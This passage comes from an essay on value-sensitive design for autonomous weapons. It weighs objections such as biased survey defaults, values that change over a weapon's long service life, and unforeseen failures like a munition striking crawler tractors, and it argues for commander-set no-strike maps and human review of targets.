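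That assumption is still disputed. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who rejects several arguments that humans have special qualities which matter morally when they kill. If his opponents are right, no camera, threshold or record could give the munition those qualities. One of Verdiesen's respondents took a similar view, writing, "There should always be a human interface in this."

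The Australian survey shows how a design exercise can hide such an objection. Participants could say in a separate question that they opposed autonomous systems, but the design tasks didn't let them reject the submarine or the drone. About 9% bought no improvements for the submarine, which the researchers say may reflect technical trouble or lack of interest. If some of them were refusing to help design a weapon, their answers instead counted as a choice for a fully autonomous submarine, because that was the slider's default setting.

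Supporters can say that the method allows designers to abandon a project. Boshuijzen-van Burken wants ethicists and designers to discuss why anyone would want autonomous weapons before they discuss how to build them. The conceptual investigation would be a natural time for this. But a team probably could not act on a conclusion against building the weapon, since the army that pays for the study usually wants one at the end of it.

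### Cases the designers did not foresee

Even designers who consulted widely and translated every value well would make most of their choices years before a strike. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) doubts that anyone can build values into autonomous systems as a single fixed solution, partly because people give the same value different weight. The same battery commander might also accept more risk to a barn when enemy guns are shelling her troops than on a quiet afternoon.

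Technology also changes values. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns people who work with swarms of machines, gives the example of systems that never get tired. Institutions that use them may come to expect constant readiness and value it more. Similarly, an army that has used searching munitions for ten years may come to see a human check on each target as an unreasonable delay, although the officers who wrote the original requirement wanted one wherever possible.

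This objection is weaker against the method in general than against its use for weapons. Friedman and her co-author David Hendry say that technology and social structure develop together, and they expect designers to repeat the investigations. A website can change every week, but a munition may spend fifteen years in a depot with its first designers' values still in its software, unless somebody pays to update it.

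Good intentions also don't prevent unexpected results. Boshuijzen-van Burken gives the example of Zoom's virtual background, which supports equality by letting people hide a room that might reveal how much money they have. But the software needed a certain contrast between a face and the room behind it, and some darker-skinned users vanished into the background. The contrast threshold was a technical setting, and it was apparently not tested by the people who would have noticed the problem at once.

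The crawler tractors in the munition example are a similar case, and here the method could make a practical difference. If a designer interviewed farmers and asked the right questions, she might hear about the tractors while the curators were still collecting pictures. She would learn more by asking farmers what they drive than what they value, since they might answer the second question with "safety", which she could have guessed.

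Designers can't settle every question by consulting people in advance. In an article from her university, UNSW (2023), Boshuijzen-van Burken asked how an autonomous drone could know that the land below it is sacred to Indigenous people, and whether it should know. A designer can't list every sacred place in every country where the munition might fly, but she can give the commander a way to mark places it must never strike, and insist that someone who knows the area fill in the map. This leaves the decision to a person who can learn about the land shortly before the attack, as does a setting that lets the commander demand more certainty than the factory minimum. By contrast, a fixed rule for barns applies to every barn in the same way, however carefully the designers consulted people about it.

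The radio message derived from the value of accountability wouldn't have saved the farmer on the first crawler tractor, because nobody at the battery can recall the munition, but it could save others. In the valley full of crawler tractors, about 30 of every 67 strikes, or 45%, hit one. The chance that none of five strikes hits a tractor is 0.55^5, or about 5%. An officer who looked at each picture would therefore have about a 95% chance of seeing a crawler tractor within five strikes, and could then stop the launches. This would work only if the battery fired one munition at a time and waited for her to look, and a battery under fire might launch twenty together.
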